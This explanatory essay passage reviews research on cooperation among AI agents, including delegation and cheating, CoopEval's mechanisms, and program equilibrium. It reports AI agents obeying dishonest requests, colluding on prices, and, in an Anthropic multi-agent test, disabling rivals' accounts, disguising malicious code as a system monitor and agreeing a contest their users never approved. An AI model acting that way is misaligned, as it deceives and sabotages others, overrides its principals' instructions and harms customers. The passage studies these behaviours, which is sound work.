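The researchers think a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without having to ask for it. The last figure probably exaggerates this effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. But the participants did lean towards profit. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the cheaters chose the most profitable setting, compared with the sixth expected if they had picked randomly among the six dishonest settings.

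People usually instruct language-model agents in ordinary words, and principals behaved better when they did so. They reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from human agents.

The agents themselves differed much more. GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest requests, while human agents carried out only 42%, even though they could earn a bonus for complying. In a second game, about tax evasion, the figures were 61% and 26%. Human agents often acted as a check on their principals' dishonesty, and replacing them with GPT-4 mostly removed that check.

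These models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The study is also about lying, and many collective failures involve no lies. A human assistant whose employer asked them to send 100 job applications would probably do so too.

Delegation may help people to cooperate in some situations. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, ran the experiment that Huynh and colleagues cite. Each group had a 90% risk of losing everything if its contributions fell short of a target. Groups of people reached the target in 8 of 12 games. When each person chose a simple programmed agent to play instead, groups succeeded in 13 of 15 games, and when people customised their agents, in 7 of 8. The researchers suggest that delegating works as a commitment, because people can't then stop contributing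 halfway through out of anger at the others.

The sample is small enough that if three fewer of the 15 groups had succeeded, the success rate would have been the same as for people. The explanation also depends on principals committing themselves by giving up the ability to intervene, and someone who can rewrite a language-model agent's instructions during the game has not done that.

### Three agents in one codebase

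Anthropic also tested what agents do when their instructions are incompatible. The researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. The researchers ran the test 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

All the models quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One Opus 4.8 agent planned to make its script look like a harmless system monitor so the others would not find it.

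How the conflict ended depended on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting out the others, or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Agents that made peace typically recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Many removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to step in.

Some Mythos 5 agents locked the others out and only later restored their access, so the 98% figure doesn't mean that the agents avoided fighting. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated, and can take forceful action more quickly.

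A truce between agents may not suit their principals. In several runs with fictional users, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which programming language performed best, though their users had not agreed to one. The agent using Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

The experiment shows that agents can start a damaging conflict without selfish goals, since each was only doing its assigned job. It can't show how common such conflicts are, because the researchers built the incompatible orders into the task, though they say behaviour in real use inspired the test. They also didn't test other companies' models or human programmers, who might have asked their manager what was going on.

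### Copies and reputations

People often cooperate because they will meet again. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the repeated version, each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another.

An agent that defects against a cooperative partner gains 1 point immediately. If the partner then stops cooperating permanently, the agent loses 1 point in each of the remaining rounds, of which there are four on average, so it loses more than it gained. But if the agent can return under a new name and find another cooperative partner, it avoids that loss. Cooperating is therefore in the agent's interest only if there is at least a 25% chance that others will recognise the agent after it defects.

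Copying makes individual agents harder to recognize. Anthropic writes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose", and its researchers note that anyone can copy an agent or give it a new purpose.

Tracing an agent to its principal would help here, as it would with sanctions. Shahidi and colleagues describe a system from the World Foundation that scans people's irises so that each person can prove they are a unique human. This would work well only if most people joined, and many may not want a company to scan their eyes.

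Agents would also have to use reputations sensibly. In one part of the *CoopEval* experiment, language-model agents got a new partner every round and could see how that partner had behaved recently. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. If agents in a market behaved this way, an honest agent might do better by deleting its history. The evidence for this is indirect, because partners lacked a record only at the start, when everyone was new.

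Sanctions also depend on somebody reporting the offence. In the communities Ostrom studied, users often did this themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says there is currently no evidence that any agent in a swarm of OpenAI agents tried to report or stop the swarm's attack. Those agents had one operator, so they may be a poor guide to how agents would treat a cheat working for a competitor.

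### Bargaining at almost no cost

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can resolve an externality by bargaining if there are no transaction costs and it is clear who has which rights. Real bargaining takes time, but Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make transaction costs very low. An agent could conduct many negotiations at once and start them long in advance. In their example, an agent begins negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

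In Gordon's fishery, a 16th boat would earn its owner $14,000 and cost the other 15 owners $15,000 in total. Those 15 could pay the newcomer $14,500 to stay away, and all 16 would be better off. But if negotiating cost each of them $100, the total of $1,600 would exceed the $1,000 gained from the deal. If AI agents could negotiate for $1 each, the deal would be worthwhile.

But the owners also have a collective problem, because each would like the others to pay. If one refuses, the other 14 would lose only $14,000 from the new boat, which is no more than its owner would earn, so the deal fails. If the owners do pay, a 17th person can threaten to launch a boat and ask for the same money. Agents that are cheap to run could make thousands of such threats. The bargain will last only if the owners can stop people from fishing without permission, in which case they don't need to pay anyone.

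Easy negotiation helps little where nobody can see whether the other side is keeping the agreement. Fishing crews can easily see whether a boat has stayed in the harbour, but firms can't easily see how many tasks a rival has automated, and a crawler operator that agrees to send fewer requests can disguise the source of the rest. Bargaining between agents is therefore most promising where a platform already records what everyone does, as a restaurant booking service does.

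AI agents may also be under less pressure to reach a deal. People often compromise because they want to get on with something else. An agent that loses little by waiting can hold out for longer, and so can the agent on the other side. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that agents may hide information to get a better price. They leave open whether easier bargaining will make people better off overall.

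### Programs that read each other

Schelling noted that dilemmas like the one with the helmets can be solved by making each choice depend on the others. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way to do this, called *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a computer program to choose on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing.

One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The table shows what happens when players can submit this matching program, one that always defects, or one that always cooperates. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma above, with A's points first.

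| | B: matching program | B: always defect | B: always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: matching program** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **A: always defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **A: always cooperate** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If B submits the matching program, A gets 2 points by submitting it too. Any other program makes B's program defect, and A then gets at most 1 point. Cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though both players are selfish and play only once.

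It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit the program that always defects. But unlike the lone helmet-wearer, a player can switch to the matching program without risk, because it never scores less than the one that always defects.

Software can show others how it will decide by letting them read its code, which people can't do. But a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect if the other program's code has a single extra space. With a language-model agent, the other side would need to see the model and its instructions, and the instructions might reveal the highest price its principal is willing to pay. The other side would also need proof that the program it has read is the one that will run. Tewolde and colleagues mention letting agents read each other's code as something to test in future work.

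Agents that can make such commitments can also use them against everyone else. Suppose the two players are shops, and cooperating means keeping prices high. The matching program would then help them run a cartel, and their customers would pay more.

Agents may not need commitments to keep prices high. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same amount, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Banning communication would therefore not have prevented the high prices.

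### Which rules get agents to cooperate

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to sustain cooperation, using six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. Every agent's goal was to maximise its own points.

The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty.

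The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- *Repetition*: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- *Reputation*: players change partners and can see how each new partner behaved in recent rounds. In a more detailed version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- *Mediation*: players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know in advance what it will do. For example, it might cooperate if everyone uses it and defect otherwise, much like the matching program.
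- *Contracts*: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract can remove the dilemma. Suppose anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma must give the other player 2 points. A defector then ends up with 1 point and a cooperator with 2, whatever the other player does, so cooperating becomes the dominant strategy. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

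The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, averaged over the four games. A score of 0% means they did as badly as if everyone had defected, and 100% means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more points gradually gained users.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch to better-paid models |
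|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, detailed history** | 23% | not calculated |
| **Reputation, simple history** | 32% | not calculated |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected, including those that answered without reasoning first. The mechanisms changed the rules rather than appealing to the agents' conscience. Most agents justified their choices at least partly by self-interest, which often led them to cooperate under the new rules.

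Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the detailed version of reputation can all sustain cooperation in theory, but their effectiveness varied widely in practice. Reputation did worst, and more information about the past made it less effective. The ranking of repetition and mediation is less certain, because the gap between them is smaller than the margin of error for repetition.

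The last column shows what could happen if principals choose models purely for their own benefit. They abandon the cooperative models when there is no mechanism. It is encouraging that with repetition, mediation or contracts, they instead abandon the models that defect or fail to use the mechanism well, because those models earn less.

These high scores depend on conditions that are hard to meet outside the laboratory. Everyone in the experiment could trust the mediator, every action was recorded correctly, and no agent could avoid a payment it owed. This setup removed the problem of observing what others do, which makes real bargains fail. The games also had at most three players.

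Contracts can also favour one side. On the scale in the table, the Gemini version without reasoning averaged 114% under contracts, more than if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 56%. A principal whose agent bargains less well could lose out under a deal that benefits the group as a whole.

### What developers can change

A few companies supply the models behind many agents, so a developer may be able to change how millions of them behave with a single update. In the classic models of collective failure, each participant has to be persuaded or compelled separately.

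Models differ in how well they cooperate. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on six games. Larger models tended to do better for the group, but model families differed even after the researchers accounted for size. Gemma 4 and OLMo were the most cooperative families, and Granite 4 and Nemotron were the least. This suggests that developers' choices affect how cooperative a model is. However, no family came close to solving the hardest game, in which agents shared a common-pool resource and only 0.5% of the results were near the best for the group.

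General instructions may not be enough to change this. When Köbis and colleagues tried to stop models from cheating, an explicit ban on cheating in the particular task, placed in the user's message, worked best, and general encouragement to behave ethically did much less. A developer can't write a specific ban for every shared resource an agent might overuse, and can't rely on users to add bans that cost them money.

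Customers may not want a restrained agent. In *CoopEval*, when no mechanism was in place, the more cooperative GPT-4o scored −13%, worse than if everyone had defected. The other models scored roughly 9% to 14%, partly because they gained from GPT-4o's cooperation. Tennenholtz and Madmon describe choosing a model as a separate game that principals play before their agents meet. In that game, a developer that restrains its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't.

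A developer with a large market share has a better chance of making restraint worthwhile. In the earlier example of ten fishing boats, boats that hold back benefit once five do so together. If five owners use the same developer's agents, the developer can make all five hold back without asking the owners to negotiate. But any one owner could gain by switching to a competitor's agent.

A platform that supplies the agents has a stronger reason to limit congestion, because congestion harms the platform itself. Shahidi and colleagues compare such agents to the shoes that a bowling alley lends its customers. A restaurant booking service whose own agents made all the reservations could limit each diner to one table a night, and diners could not get around the limit by bringing an agent that books more. But the service could also steer diners to the restaurants that pay it most.

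A rule that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of switching. Checking a handful of companies would also be easier than checking millions of users. But people can modify downloadable models like the ones Kumar and colleagues tested, so those with the most to gain could still run an agent that doesn't hold back.
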